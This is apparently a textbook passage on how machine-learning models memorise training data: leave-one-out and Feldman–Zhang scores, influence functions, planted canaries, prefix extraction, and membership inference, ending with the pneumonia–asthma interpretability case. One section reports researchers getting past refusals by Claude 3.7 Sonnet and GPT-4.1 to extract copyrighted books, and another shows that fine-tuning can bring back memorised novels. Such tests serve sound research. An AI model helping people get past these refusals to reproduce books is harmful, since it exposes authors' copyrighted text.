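A deep network has no counterpart to e/(1 - h). Removing an example from linear regression changes only the weights, but removing one from a network also changes the learned features, through a long series of training steps that each start from the result of the last. Random choices in training add variation, so one retrained network is not enough. Estimating a score with a standard deviation of 0.1 takes roughly 100 runs per example, or five million runs for 50,000 images.

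### Thousands of networks on random subsets

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, used the same training runs to score every example. They trained 4,000 networks on CIFAR-100, each on a random 70% of the training images, so any given image was in the training set of about 2,800 networks and missing from that of about 1,200. They also used these networks to measure the influence of each training image on each test image, which is how much including the training image changes the chance of labelling the test image correctly. Training on fewer images lowered test accuracy from about 76% to 72.3%, so the scores describe slightly weaker networks than one trained on the full set.

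Of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-100, 18,099 scored above 0.25. On ImageNet, where Feldman and Zhang trained 2,000 networks, about 32% of the images scored at least 0.3. Far fewer did so on MNIST, a large and uniform collection of handwritten digits. The high-scoring images were a mix of unusual views, ambiguous pictures and mislabeled examples.

Memorisation seems to help the networks classify new images. Removing the memorised 32% of ImageNet training images lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for removing the same number at random. That difference is small, but a second experiment was more precise. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs in which a memorised training image raised the chance of a correct answer on one test image by at least 0.15, and found 1,015 such pairs in CIFAR-100. Removing the training images in these pairs, at most about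 2% of the training set, lowered test accuracy from 76.06% to 73.52%. Nearly all the loss came from the 888 test images in the pairs, on which accuracy fell from 72% to 45%.

Most of those test images depended strongly on just one training image, and the two usually looked alike. Pairs with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same session. Part of the benefit on CIFAR-100 therefore comes from contamination and would not carry over to a clean test set. More than 80% of the pairs had an influence below 0.4, and most of these showed similar objects in different photographs, so contamination is unlikely to explain the whole benefit.

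### Cheaper estimates and their errors

One shortcut is to keep the learned representation fixed and retrain only the last layer. Feldman and Zhang tried this on CIFAR-100 and cut the training time by a factor of 720, but only 38 images scored above 0.25, instead of 18,099. They had trained the representation on all the images, so leaving an image out when retraining the last layer did not remove its effect on the representation. Hand-designed features avoid this problem unless the designer chose them by looking at the same data.

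Influence functions, which come from robust statistics, estimate the effect of removing an example from the slope and curvature of the loss:

change in test loss ≈ (1/n) · g_testᵀ H⁻¹ g

Here g is the gradient of the loss on the removed example, and H, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. Removing the example removes its contribution to the training gradient, and the inverse of H converts that change into a shift in the parameters. The gradient of the loss on the test example, g_test, converts that shift into a change in test loss.

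The approximation can be poor even for a straight line. When (0, 0) is left out of the three-point example, it puts the new prediction at x = 0 at 0.275, but the true value is 0.9, because the approximation leaves out the factor 1/(1 - h), which is 6 at that point. For a point with leverage 0.01, the error would be only 1%. In regression, influence functions are therefore least accurate for the observations with the most leverage over their own predictions, which are the ones a search for memorisation is meant to find.

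The formula is also harder to apply to deep networks because it assumes that training has reached the single lowest point of a bowl-shaped loss. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) notes that a neural network's Hessian has no inverse, so practitioners have to approximate one. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017) reports that the estimates matched actual retraining well on handwritten digits, including for a convolutional network. However, that network was retrained from its finished weights, which makes agreement easier than retraining from scratch. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) found the estimates fairly accurate for shallow networks and often wrong for deeper ones, with large differences between test points.

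*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) also found that influence estimates agree poorly with retraining for networks with several layers. It argues that the estimates instead approximate the effect of adjusting the trained network to drop an example while otherwise keeping it close to its current state. This effect is still useful for finding mislabelled examples, but it differs from the one Feldman asked about, which involves a network that was never trained on the example.

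With enough computation, the derivative can be exact. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) describes a method that fixes the starting weights and the order of the data, then differentiates through the whole of training, if training is smooth enough. But even an exact derivative describes the effect of slightly reducing an example's weight, and the straight line shows how much this can differ from the effect of removing the example. For language models, *Under the Influence* (2026) warns that a training text may score highly because it shares some incidental feature with the query, and that earlier evaluations did not check for this.

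Recording each example's loss during training takes almost no extra computation. Networks tend to learn widely shared patterns first. The largest network in Kubo and colleagues' study, for example, fitted the correct labels long before the wrong ones. An example whose loss stays high until late in training may therefore have been memorised. A related signal is forgetting, when a network classifies an example correctly and later gets it wrong. Feldman and Zhang cite evidence that examples a network never forgets tend to contribute little to test accuracy, but they add that forgetting is not directly related to their score. An example that is learned late or forgotten may simply be difficult. Only a comparison with networks trained without it can show whether the rest of the data would have been enough to classify it correctly.

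Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, measure memorisation during a single training run. They give every training image a fixed, randomly chosen second label and add a small output layer, or head, that learns to predict this label from the network's last representation. The random labels train only the head, so they don't change the rest of the network. On ImageNet, with 100,000 possible random labels, the head eventually predicted the correct one for about 70% of the images. A head attached to an untrained network failed, so training on the real labels had made the representation specific enough to identify individual images.

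A larger head can recover more labels from the same network, so the 70% figure is not the share of images the network had memorised. Becker and colleagues compared the head's accuracy on each CIFAR-100 image with Feldman and Zhang's type of score and found a correlation of only 0.08. Noise can't explain this, since repeated measurements with the heads correlated at about 0.9. The head is closer to leverage because it measures whether the network could attach an arbitrary label to an image, while Feldman's score measures whether the network needed that image to get its real label right. If two nearly identical photographs differ from everything else in their class, the network can learn the label of either one from the other, so both get a low Feldman score even if the network has memorised them.

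### Why rare cases reward memorisation

Feldman argues that for many types of data, no learner can reach the best possible accuracy without memorising. A class such as "bird" contains many kinds of picture, from common species in ordinary poses to a long tail of rare species and odd angles. The learner has no advance information about how common each kind is, and it may be unable to label pictures of a given kind reliably until it has trained on one.

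Suppose a training set has 1,000 examples. Besides the common kinds, the data source contains 100 rare kinds, each making up one case in 1,000, and 100,000 oddities, each making up one case in a million. On average, about 37 of the rare kinds and 100 of the oddities will appear in the training set exactly once. Memorising the 37 rare kinds raises accuracy on new cases by up to 3.7 percentage points, while memorising the 100 oddities raises it by 0.01 points. Because the learner has seen each of these 137 kinds only once, it can't distinguish the rare kinds from the oddities, so it has to memorise them all to gain the 3.7 points.

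Feldman's theorem puts a price on refusing to memorise:

expected error ≥ lowest possible error + τ · (expected number of once-seen examples the model gets wrong)

τ is the average frequency, in new data, of a kind that has appeared once in training, and is about 0.00027 in the example. Feldman also considers a Zipf distribution, in which the second most common kind is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 kinds and 50,000 training examples, about 17% of the examples are the only one of their kind, and τ is at least 0.47/50,000. With ten equally common classes, the lowest possible error is about 15%, and a learner that only guesses the labels of those examples has an error about 7 points higher.

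The argument also applies to some mislabelled examples. If an example is the only one of its kind, its recorded label is usually the best evidence available, so the learner should memorise it even though a few such labels will be wrong. If a mislabelled example belongs to a common kind, the other examples of that kind show the correct label, and memorising the wrong one can be harmful.

The theorem depends heavily on the assumption that the learner cannot work out a kind's label before seeing an example. But a rare bird shares feathers and a beak with common birds, and the better a network's features generalise, the less it gains from memorising. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, considers it unclear how far such results extend to more typical datasets. Feldman and Zhang's pairs are the best evidence that the results hold for real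 photographs. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorising rare examples also helps a model handle new combinations of them.

### Learning a rule and storing exceptions

Some tasks require memorisation. An English speaker needs the rule that turns "jump" into "jumped" and also has to remember that "go" becomes "went". *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) studies a simple mathematical version of such a task. Each input x is a list of random numbers. With probability 1 - ε, its label follows a hidden rule, the sign of a fixed weighted sum of those numbers. With probability ε, the label is set by a coin flip and represents a fact that the model has to memorise. The paper measures the share of new inputs on which the model breaks the rule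 and the share of facts in the training set that it gets wrong.

During training, facts are indistinguishable from label noise, but the evaluation penalises a model for failing to fit them. A linear model cannot achieve low error on both the rule and the facts. If it recovers the rule exactly, it gets half the facts wrong, and adjusting it to fit the facts makes it less accurate on the rule.

Kernel methods, which like Wilson's Gaussian process rely on a fixed similarity measure, can both learn the rule and recall the facts. Their performance on this task depends only on the strength of the measure's linear part, which learns the rule, and of its nonlinear part, which can store facts. With squared-error loss, one ratio of these strengths lets the model recall every fact and reach the lowest rule error possible with these kernels. When 10% of the labels were facts, that error was 20.8% at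 the amount of data Farné and colleagues chose, compared with 20.1% for the best possible method. If the linear part is relatively stronger, the model needs regularisation to learn the rule equally well and then forgets some facts. A weaker linear part still lets the model recall every fact, but it learns the rule less well. With much more data, these kernels fall further behind the best possible method, because their error is inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of data, while the best possible error is inversely proportional to the amount itself.

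Farné and colleagues then tested learned features on photographs from CIFAR-10. The rule was to tell cats from dogs, and the facts were random labels given to 1,228 cars. They trained convolutional networks, froze the representations and refitted the last layer with different amounts of regularisation. With an untrained two-layer network, the amount that worked best on new cats and dogs left many of the cars' labels wrongly predicted. Training the two layers improved both results, but there was still a trade-off between them. With a trained four-layer network, the best amount for cats and dogs still let the network predict every car's label correctly. The test was fairly easy in one respect, because cars look nothing like cats or dogs and a network can store their labels without changing how it separates the two animals. An exception that closely resembles the ordinary cases, such as a cat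 labelled as a dog, would be a harder test.

### When memorisation is a fault

Suppressing memorisation can raise or lower a model's test accuracy. Becker and colleagues tested this by penalising a network whenever the extra head could predict the random labels. On ImageNet, the penalty raised test accuracy by 1.5 points to 68.5%. The gain disappeared when they reshuffled the random labels on every pass through the data, which suggests that it came from reduced memorisation rather than a side effect of the penalty. On CIFAR-100, the penalty lowered test accuracy, partly because the dataset's training and test sets share duplicates.

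The number of examples of each kind seems to explain much of the difference. When Becker and colleagues trained on smaller subsets of ImageNet, the penalty stopped helping, although the networks memorised more. On a version of ImageNet with very uneven class sizes, the penalised network failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 training images. The penalty helped considerably when the researchers added wrong labels to ordinary ImageNet. Anyone who limits memorisation should therefore measure accuracy on rare groups separately.

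A high memorisation score is a reason to inspect the example. If the label is wrong, it can be corrected. If a near-copy is in the test set, one of the two can be removed. If the example is correct but rare, collecting more like it is better than deleting it. Hoaglin and Welsch similarly treated high leverage as a reason to investigate data, not to discard it automatically.

A model can store information from a training example even when that example's score is low. Entering (0, 0) twice in the three-point example lowers the leverage of each copy from 0.833 to 0.455, because if one copy is removed, the other still keeps the fitted line near that point. Leave-one-out scores also miss shortcuts. If a classifier recognises cows by the grass, removing one photograph of a cow on grass changes almost nothing, since the classifier can learn the same rule from the others.

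## Testing whether a language model has stored particular text

Leave-one-out scores can miss a text that a language model has stored from many copies, so finding out whether a model has stored a particular text requires testing for the text itself.

Many traditional models need little testing for stored training data. Anyone who has a nearest-neighbour classifier can look up the training records in it. A kernel support vector machine, which classifies new cases by their similarity to stored ones, keeps only the training examples that fix the boundary between the classes (the support vectors). A regression on 30 named features keeps 31 numbers, which take up 124 bytes at 32 bits each, about as much as a line and a half of plain text. Such a model can still store a single value. If one column is 1 for a single patient and 0 for everyone else, the model fits that patient's outcome exactly (another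 case of a leverage of 1), but an analyst can see that column and delete it.

A language model has billions of parameters, and nobody can identify the ones that hold a given passage. Ordinary error figures don't reveal stored text either. A random ten-digit number carries about 33 bits of information, so memorising one in a training set of a billion tokens lowers the average training loss by only 33 billionths of a bit per token. In *The Secret Sharer*, Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018) trained two language models to almost the same accuracy with different settings. One memorised a random sequence of words they had added to the training text much more strongly than the other.

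### How much a model can hold

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured the storage capacity of small models built like GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They trained the models on random tokens, so that there was no general pattern to learn and any improvement had to come from memorisation. Each token was one of 2,048 equally likely symbols and so carried 11 bits, which makes 704 bits for a sequence of 64 tokens. If a model gives a sequence the probability p, someone who has the model can encode the sequence in -log₂ p bits, and so

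stored information = 704 - (-log₂ p)

If training raises the probability of each correct token from 1/2,048 to 1/4, the information needed to encode a 64-token sequence falls from 704 bits to 128. The model stores the other 576 bits.

As Morris and colleagues enlarged the training set, the total information their models stored rose and then levelled off. The maximum was roughly proportional to the number of parameters, at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Increasing the precision of each parameter from 16 to 32 bits raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the extra bits did not add storage capacity.

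The number of bits a model can store per parameter depends on the setup. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) ran a similar experiment with random labels on another family of small transformers and found about 0.8 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of about 2 bits, based on made-up facts. The largest models that Morris and colleagues trained on random tokens had about 20 million parameters, so applying their figure to a model with 8 billion parameters means extrapolating by a factor of 400.

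With that caution, 8 billion parameters at 3.6 bits each can hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. One model of this size was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so it has a capacity of about 0.002 bits per training token. If a good language model can compress ordinary text to about 3 bits per token, the 8-billion-parameter model could store at most 0.06% of its training text, and that would use all of its capacity.

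The model therefore has to store text selectively, but the low average is little evidence of whether it has stored a particular book. A novel of 100,000 words has about 130,000 tokens and, at 3 bits each, needs 49 kilobytes. The same 3.6 gigabytes could hold more than 70,000 such novels.

Morris and colleagues also trained models on real web text from which they had carefully removed duplicates. When the training set was very small, the models could complete every training passage from its first 32 tokens. As the training set grew, the success rate fell until it was almost the same as on unseen passages, which the models could only guess. Most real training sets contain many repeats, and these account for much of what models store.

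### Planted strings

A developer can measure memorisation by planting a random string, often called a canary, in the training data. In one experiment, Carlini and colleagues added the sentence "The random number is 281265017" to five megabytes of financial news and trained a network with about 600,000 parameters on it. They then had the network assign a probability to the same sentence with each of the billion possible nine-digit numbers and ranked the results. The score is

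exposure = log₂(number of possible strings) - log₂(rank of the planted string)

With a billion possibilities, the string ranked first has an exposure of 29.9, the one ranked 1,000th has 19.9, and one ranked in the middle has 1. The planted number ranked first, and the network gave it about 15 times the probability of the runner-up, which differed from it by one digit.

If the string were not in the training data, every rank would be equally likely, and an exposure of 10 or more would occur by chance only once in 1,024 tries. The test therefore has a known false alarm rate, provided that the developer draws the string at random from the set used for the ranking. This condition matters because a developer who chose the string by hand might pick one like 123456789, which a model might rank highly without having seen it in this sentence. The developer also has to train the test model in the same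 way as the final one, because the optimiser, the number of steps and other settings affect memorisation.

A string can have high exposure even if the model would not output it. In the example, the planted number began with 2, but the network's most likely first digit was 0, so a user who let it finish the sentence would have seen a different number. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), which plants codes in fine-tuning data, therefore measures exposure and recovery separately. Comparing probabilities can reveal a slight trace of a code even when the model's responses show none.

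*The Secret Sharer* also shows that the usual precautions against overfitting don't prevent this kind of storage. When Carlini and colleagues trained on only 5% of the news text, so that the network soon began to overfit, exposure peaked on the tenth pass through the data, just when the test loss was lowest. Stopping training then would have kept the network at its peak of memorisation. Weight decay reduced the overfitting without changing the exposure, and dropout, which switches off random units during training, had no significant effect.

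The network could store one number from its training set without having room for the whole set. Its parameters originally took up 2.4 megabytes, more than the 1.7 megabytes of the compressed news text it was trained on. Carlini and colleagues rounded each parameter to one of 256 values, which cut the total to 0.6 megabytes, and they could still recover the number.

How strongly a model memorises a string depends on how often the string appears in the training data and how much other text the data contains. In a translation model trained on 100,000 sentence pairs, planting a number in the data once made it about 1,000 times as likely as chance would suggest, and planting it four times led to complete memorisation. Google's Smart Compose, which suggests how to finish sentences in emails, was trained on billions of word sequences. In that model, very rare strings left no measurable trace, and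 even 10,000 copies of a string produced an exposure of only 10.

Planted strings might be easier for a model to store than real secrets. To check this, Carlini and colleagues trained separate models on the emails of individual employees of Enron, a bankrupt energy company. The emails contained ten credit card and social security numbers, and the researchers recovered three of them from the models.

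This test measures how readily a model trained with a given procedure stores strings of a certain kind. It can't show whether another company's finished model has stored a particular article, because the testers planted no strings in that model's training data.

### Extraction by prefix

Extraction tests a finished model by giving it the beginning of a training passage and checking whether it produces the rest. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines a string as extractable with k tokens of context if the model outputs it exactly when prompted with the k tokens that precede it in the training data. The model must pick the most probable token at every step.

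They applied this definition to GPT-Neo, a family of models with 125 million to 6 billion parameters, and required an exact match over 50 tokens. The training data, a public collection called the Pile, were available to them, so they could count how often each passage occurred. Three things made extraction more likely:

- **Model size.** A tenfold increase in parameters raised the share of extractable passages by 19 percentage points.
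- **Repetition.** The models rarely reproduced passages that occurred only a few times, but the rate climbed steadily for passages with up to 900 copies.
- **Length of the prompt.** The largest model completed 33% of the passages when given 50 tokens and 65% when given 450.

These percentages come from a sample that deliberately overrepresents repeated passages, so they don't apply to the whole training set. Carlini and colleagues estimate that the largest model has stored at least 1% of the whole set.

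Limited capacity may explain why repetition matters so much. Storing a passage takes the same capacity however often the passage occurs, but it lowers the training loss more with each further copy. A model therefore tends to store a licence notice that appears on thousands of web pages rather than a letter that appears once. This would also explain why models trained on deduplicated text lost their advantage on training passages.

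As with benchmark questions, a correct completion doesn't prove that the model saw the passage. As a control, Carlini and colleagues gave the same prompts to GPT-2, which had trained on a different collection of web text. It completed about 6% of the passages, compared with 40% for a GPT-Neo model of similar size. Most of the passages GPT-2 completed were number sequences, repeated tokens or common phrases. Some of them may have been in GPT-2's own training data, so 6% probably overestimates how many a model can guess. The test therefore needs long passages that are hard to guess and a similar model that did not train on them.

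Failure to extract a passage is weak evidence that the model hasn't stored it. The largest model had stored some passages that it completed only from the longer prompts, and an investigator using 50-token prompts would have missed them. Exact matching also misses passages that the model reproduces with one word changed.

### Books from commercial models

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They gave the models a short opening from each book and asked them to continue it. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 refused at first, and the researchers had to get past their safeguards. The table shows the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

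| Model | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage, in words |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | 6,658 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | 9,070 |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | 6,337 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | 821 |

The scoring counted only passages of at least 100 words that matched the book almost exactly and came in the right order. GPT-4.1's output for *A Game of Thrones* contained the book's characters and events but scored 0% because the wording was different. A model couldn't plausibly produce thousands of matching words in a row by guessing.

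As a control, Ahmed and colleagues used *The Society of Unknowable Objects*, a novel published on July 31, 2025, after the training cutoffs of all four models. None of the models could continue its opening. This was only one control book, but the result depends less on it because the matches were long. The models also couldn't continue the opening of *The Duchess War*, from 2012, although it is in a collection of pirated books that developers have often used for training. Failure at this step therefore doesn't show whether a model never saw a book or saw it without storing it.

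The results for Harry Potter are not typical. The researchers mostly chose books that an earlier study had found to be heavily memorised by another model, yet most runs recovered 10% or less of the book. Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced nearly all of three other books, *1984*, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. Even a small percentage can be a lot of text, since 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* is about 3,700 words.

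The table also does not rank the models by how much they have memorised. Ahmed and colleagues used different settings for each model and make no such comparison. GPT-4.1's figure is low partly because the model refused to continue at the end of the first chapter. When the researchers restarted from the beginning of each chapter, they recovered more text from the books they tried this on.

### Text that appeared only after fine-tuning

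A model that does not produce a book when asked may still have stored it. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three commercial models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, on novels by Haruki Murakami. (Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples.) The models then reproduced text from books by 32 other authors. The researchers' prompts described the events of a scene without quoting it at length, and they excluded any phrases already in the prompt from the scoring.

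Coverage here means the share of a book's words that are in a run of five or more words that also appears in at least one of the model's outputs. The model produces 100 outputs for each excerpt. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o's average coverage was 7.4%, and its longest match in any book was 26 words. After fine-tuning on Murakami, average coverage across the three models was 48.5%.

The 48.5% average overstates how much text the models recited, because it includes five-word runs such as "at the end of the", which occur in many books. When Liu and colleagues compared books with text that the fine-tuned models had generated for unrelated books, coverage was still 11.1%, so GPT-4o's 7.4% was no sign of memorisation. Of the words counted in the 48.5%, 76.6% were in runs of five to nine words and only 5.6% were in runs of 50 or more. These long runs therefore covered about 3% of a book on average.

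The long runs are much better evidence, and in a few books they covered a large share of the text. GPT-4o reproduced 68.9% of *Coraline* in runs of at least 50 words, and the longest run in the study exceeded 460 words.

The fine-tuning data did not include these books, so the models must have stored the text earlier. Two further experiments support this. Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, led models to reproduce about as much of *The Handmaid's Tale* as fine-tuning on Murakami did. Fine-tuning for the same task on machine-written stories led them to reproduce very little. Liu and colleagues infer that fine-tuning on text from the models' earlier training reactivates memorized text from other books.

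Llama 3.1 405B provides more direct evidence because its developer has published versions from before and after its training as an assistant. The earlier version reached 92.0% coverage, while the assistant version reached between 10.5% and 24.5%. Fine-tuning the assistant version on Murakami raised its coverage to between 49.7% and 80.3%. Training as an assistant had mostly stopped the model from producing the text but had not removed it. Showing that a model has unlearned a text therefore requires testing whether fine-tuning can recover it.

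Repetition again seems to affect what the models stored. Books with more ratings on Goodreads tended to have higher coverage (rank correlation 0.70), and people quote and copy popular books most. All three models tended to reproduce the same parts of the same books, which suggests that their training data overlapped.

It is less clear whether the models learned the books from complete copies or from excerpts on the web. About 90% of the runs longer than 150 words had no exact match in two large collections of web text, but only about 13% had no match when Liu and colleagues ignored capital letters and punctuation. Most of these runs were therefore on the web in nearly the same form. The researchers also point out that 80 of their 81 test books are in well-known pirated collections, but this shows only that developers could have used complete copies.

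### Membership inference without reference models

Membership inference tests only whether a given text was in the training set, so it can use traces too weak for the model to reproduce the text. The simplest method measures the model's loss on the text and classifies it as training data if the loss is below a chosen cut-off. In some of their small models, Morris and colleagues could identify training passages with a score of 0.97, where guessing gives 0.5, but could not extract any of them.

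The generalisation gap is the average difference in loss between new texts and training texts. The method therefore works well on a badly overfitted model. A large language model is usually trained on most of its text only about once and has a small gap, so the method has little difference to detect.

Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tested how well five methods could distinguish a model's training texts from unseen texts from the same sources. They used the Pythia models, the largest of which has 12 billion parameters, and measured each method's AUC, where 0.5 means guessing. No method reached 0.6 on text other than computer code. On a sample from the whole training collection, the simple loss method scored 0.513 with the largest model.

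Overlap between texts makes it harder to tell whether a model trained on a particular text, and less clear what that means. In unseen Wikipedia articles, an average of 32.5% of seven-word runs also occurred in the training data, and for computer code the figure was 76.9%. Much of an article's wording can therefore be in the training data even if the article itself is not. The methods can also miss a near-copy of a private document. When Duan and colleagues changed a few words in a training text, the methods confidently classified it as unseen.

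Earlier studies had reported much better results, with AUCs of around 0.8. Many of them used texts from before the model's training cut-off as members and texts from after it as non-members. But newer texts also mention newer events and share fewer phrases with the training data, so the methods could have separated old text from new without detecting membership at all. A model meant to detect pneumonia can take the same kind of shortcut by learning to recognise the hospital instead. A valid test needs members and non-members from the same source and the same period, preferably from a random split made before training.

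### Membership inference with reference models

The loss also depends on how predictable a text is. A proverb has a low loss in any model, and a page of unusual names has a high loss even in a model that trained on it. A reference model, trained without the text, can correct for this:

score = loss in the tested model - loss in the reference model

Suppose a proverb has a loss of 1.0 in both models. Its score, the tested model's loss minus the reference model's loss, is 0. A private letter has a loss of 3.0 in the tested model and 3.6 in the reference model, and its score of -0.6 suggests that the tested model was trained on it. A test using only the tested model's loss would have picked the proverb instead, because its loss is lower.

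This correction is valid only if the reference model was trained on the same kind of text but not on the text being tested. Duan and colleagues found that such models are hard to find because developers all collect their training data from the web. With the best reference model available to them, the method did slightly better overall than the others but was still close to chance.

To find out whether a better attack would succeed, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained their own reference models, more than 4,000 in all. The models had between 10 million and 1 billion parameters. For each attack they used 128 reference models, each trained on a random half of the data, so that any given text was in the training set of about half of them. They then compared the tested model's loss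 on the text with the losses in both groups:

likelihood ratio = P(this loss | text in training) / P(this loss | text left out)

It is the comparison in Feldman's memorisation score, used here to work out whether the example was there.

Suppose a text's loss averages 2.9 in models trained on it and 3.1 in models that weren't, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both groups. If the tested model's loss is 2.9, the likelihood ratio is 7.4 in favour of membership. If training on the text instead lowers its loss by only 0.02 on average, a loss equal to the average for models trained on it gives a ratio of 1.02, which is almost no evidence. Using more reference models makes the estimates of the two averages more precise but doesn't increase the difference between them. In the experiments, doubling the number of reference models from 128 to 256 barely improved the results.

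After each model trained for one pass on an amount of data suited to its size, the attack's AUC was between 0.55 and 0.70. This was clearly better than chance but not good enough to settle whether a model had trained on a particular text. Larger models were not consistently easier to attack. The AUC was highest for a model with 85 million parameters and lowest for one with 489 million.

Repetition also made it easier to identify texts from the training data. When Hayes and colleagues trained a model with 44 million parameters twice on half the data instead of once on all of it, the AUC rose from 0.62 to 0.74. However, they found no correlation between how easily they could identify a text as a member of the training data and how easily they could extract it, so an auditor can't substitute one test for the other.

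These models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, while the 8-billion-parameter model in the capacity calculation trained on 1,875. Morris and colleagues predict from their own experiments that the simple loss method does no better than chance on an average text once a model has trained on 100 or more tokens per parameter. The formula behind this prediction was usually accurate to within a few points when they checked it on models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. The formula doesn't cover stronger attacks or texts with many copies in the training data.

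### Testing a whole set of texts

A publisher may care more about whether a model trained on its archive than about any one article. Weak signals from many articles can add up to strong evidence. *Membership Inference Attacks on Large-Scale Models* (2025), a survey, cites methods designed for whole datasets.

Suppose a method has an AUC of 0.55 on single texts. If the scores of members and non-members follow bell curves with the same spread, the members' average is 0.18 standard deviations higher. With ten suspect texts and ten control texts, the expected difference is 0.4 standard errors, which is indistinguishable from chance. With 1,000 of each, it is 4 standard errors, which would almost never arise by chance.

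But a large sample also magnifies any other difference between the groups. If the control articles are slightly newer and this alone shifts their scores by 0.1 standard deviations, 1,000 texts in each group will show a difference of 2.2 standard errors even if the model never saw the archive. A publisher therefore needs control articles as similar as possible to the published ones, such as finished pieces from the same months that it held back at random. The test that compares a benchmark's published order with shuffled orders avoids this problem because both versions contain the same items.

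## Finding which inputs drive a prediction

A model can base its predictions on the wrong inputs even if it is free of contamination and stores no private text. Investigators can test whether it relies on a cue by moving or removing that cue, but they first need to suspect it. If a model has a few dozen named features, someone can look through everything it has learned and notice a mistake. For a deep network, investigators usually need an explanation method, which estimates how much each part of an input contributed to a prediction.

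### An asthma rule in a pneumonia model

In the mid-1990s, researchers compared several ways of predicting whether a patient with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset, a network had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. On another, with 14,199 patients and 46 features, the lead was about 0.02. The researchers still chose logistic regression, because a less accurate method that produced readable rules had linked a history of asthma to a lower risk of death.

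Doctors consider asthma a serious danger in pneumonia. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) recalls that when the researchers asked doctors about the model's rule that asthma lowers the risk of death, the doctors thought it was probably true of the data. Patients with asthma tend to notice breathing trouble early, and hospitals usually admitted them at once, often to intensive care. This treatment worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. A hospital that relied on the model might have sent asthma patients home without this care.

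Logistic regression had learned the same pattern, as a negative weight on the asthma column, and the researchers could simply change that weight. They were sure that the neural networks had learned it too. Because the inputs had names, one could check by switching asthma from "no" to "yes" in each patient's record and seeing whether the predicted risk fell. But the researchers worried more about similar faults that nobody had guessed. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also get unusually intensive care, and a network might then rate them as low-risk. Switching every feature in turn would expose the simplest of these faults, but it could miss those that depend on a combination of features.

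Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the larger question with a generalised additive model, which they trained on 9,847 of the 14,199 patients:

log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

Each fⱼ is a curve, learned from the data, that shows how one feature affects the risk, and each fⱼₖ does the same for a pair of features. The model used all 46 features and ten pairs, so 56 graphs describe it completely. The table gives the AUC of each method on the remaining 4,352 patients.

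| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest | 0.846 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 |
| Additive model, single features only | 0.854 |
| Additive model with ten pairs | 0.858 |

The differences are small, but on these data the researchers lost no accuracy by choosing a model they could interpret. Caruana says it was about as accurate as the best of the old networks.

The graphs showed the asthma pattern again, along with two others that the project had missed in the 1990s. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, perhaps because these patients also got earlier and more intensive care. If the researchers had corrected a network for asthma alone and then used it in the hospital, it might still have had the other two faults.

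The age curve also showed ordinary overfitting, dropping after 100, where there were very few patients. Caruana and colleagues had refitted the model 100 times on resampled data, and the refits varied enough at those ages that the drop might not be real. The heart-rate curve showed that no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, apparently because staff had entered every normal rate as 0.

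### Why the test set could not reveal the fault

The patients in the test set had received the usual care, so asthma predicted survival among them as well. Suppose 5% of asthmatic patients die when hospitals treat them intensively, and 20% would die if sent home. On the test set, a model that predicts 5% for these patients has a mean squared error of 0.0475, and one that predicts 20% has an error of 0.07. Held-out error therefore favours the model that would send them home. A larger test set would only make this preference more certain, and so would a new hospital with the same habits. (This is a structural failure rather than underspecification, because the data prefer the wrong rule.)

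There is no evidence of how asthmatic patients fare without prompt treatment, and doctors can't ethically withhold treatment to get it. Caruana also points out that the low figure is correct for some purposes. An insurer estimating future costs should use it, because its customers will get the usual care. The figure is a fault here only because the model was meant to find the patients who need a hospital bed.

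### Editing one term

An additive model sums its terms, so the researchers could repair the asthma term without touching the others. They could delete its graph or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Suppose a patient's log-odds are -2.2, which is a 10% risk of death, and asthma contributes -0.5. Deleting the term gives -1.7, or about 15%. Redrawing it as +0.5 gives -1.2, or about 23%. Each term averages zero over the training patients, so deleting one leaves the average log-odds unchanged. Redrawing requires a number that can't be estimated from the data, so someone with medical knowledge has to choose it.

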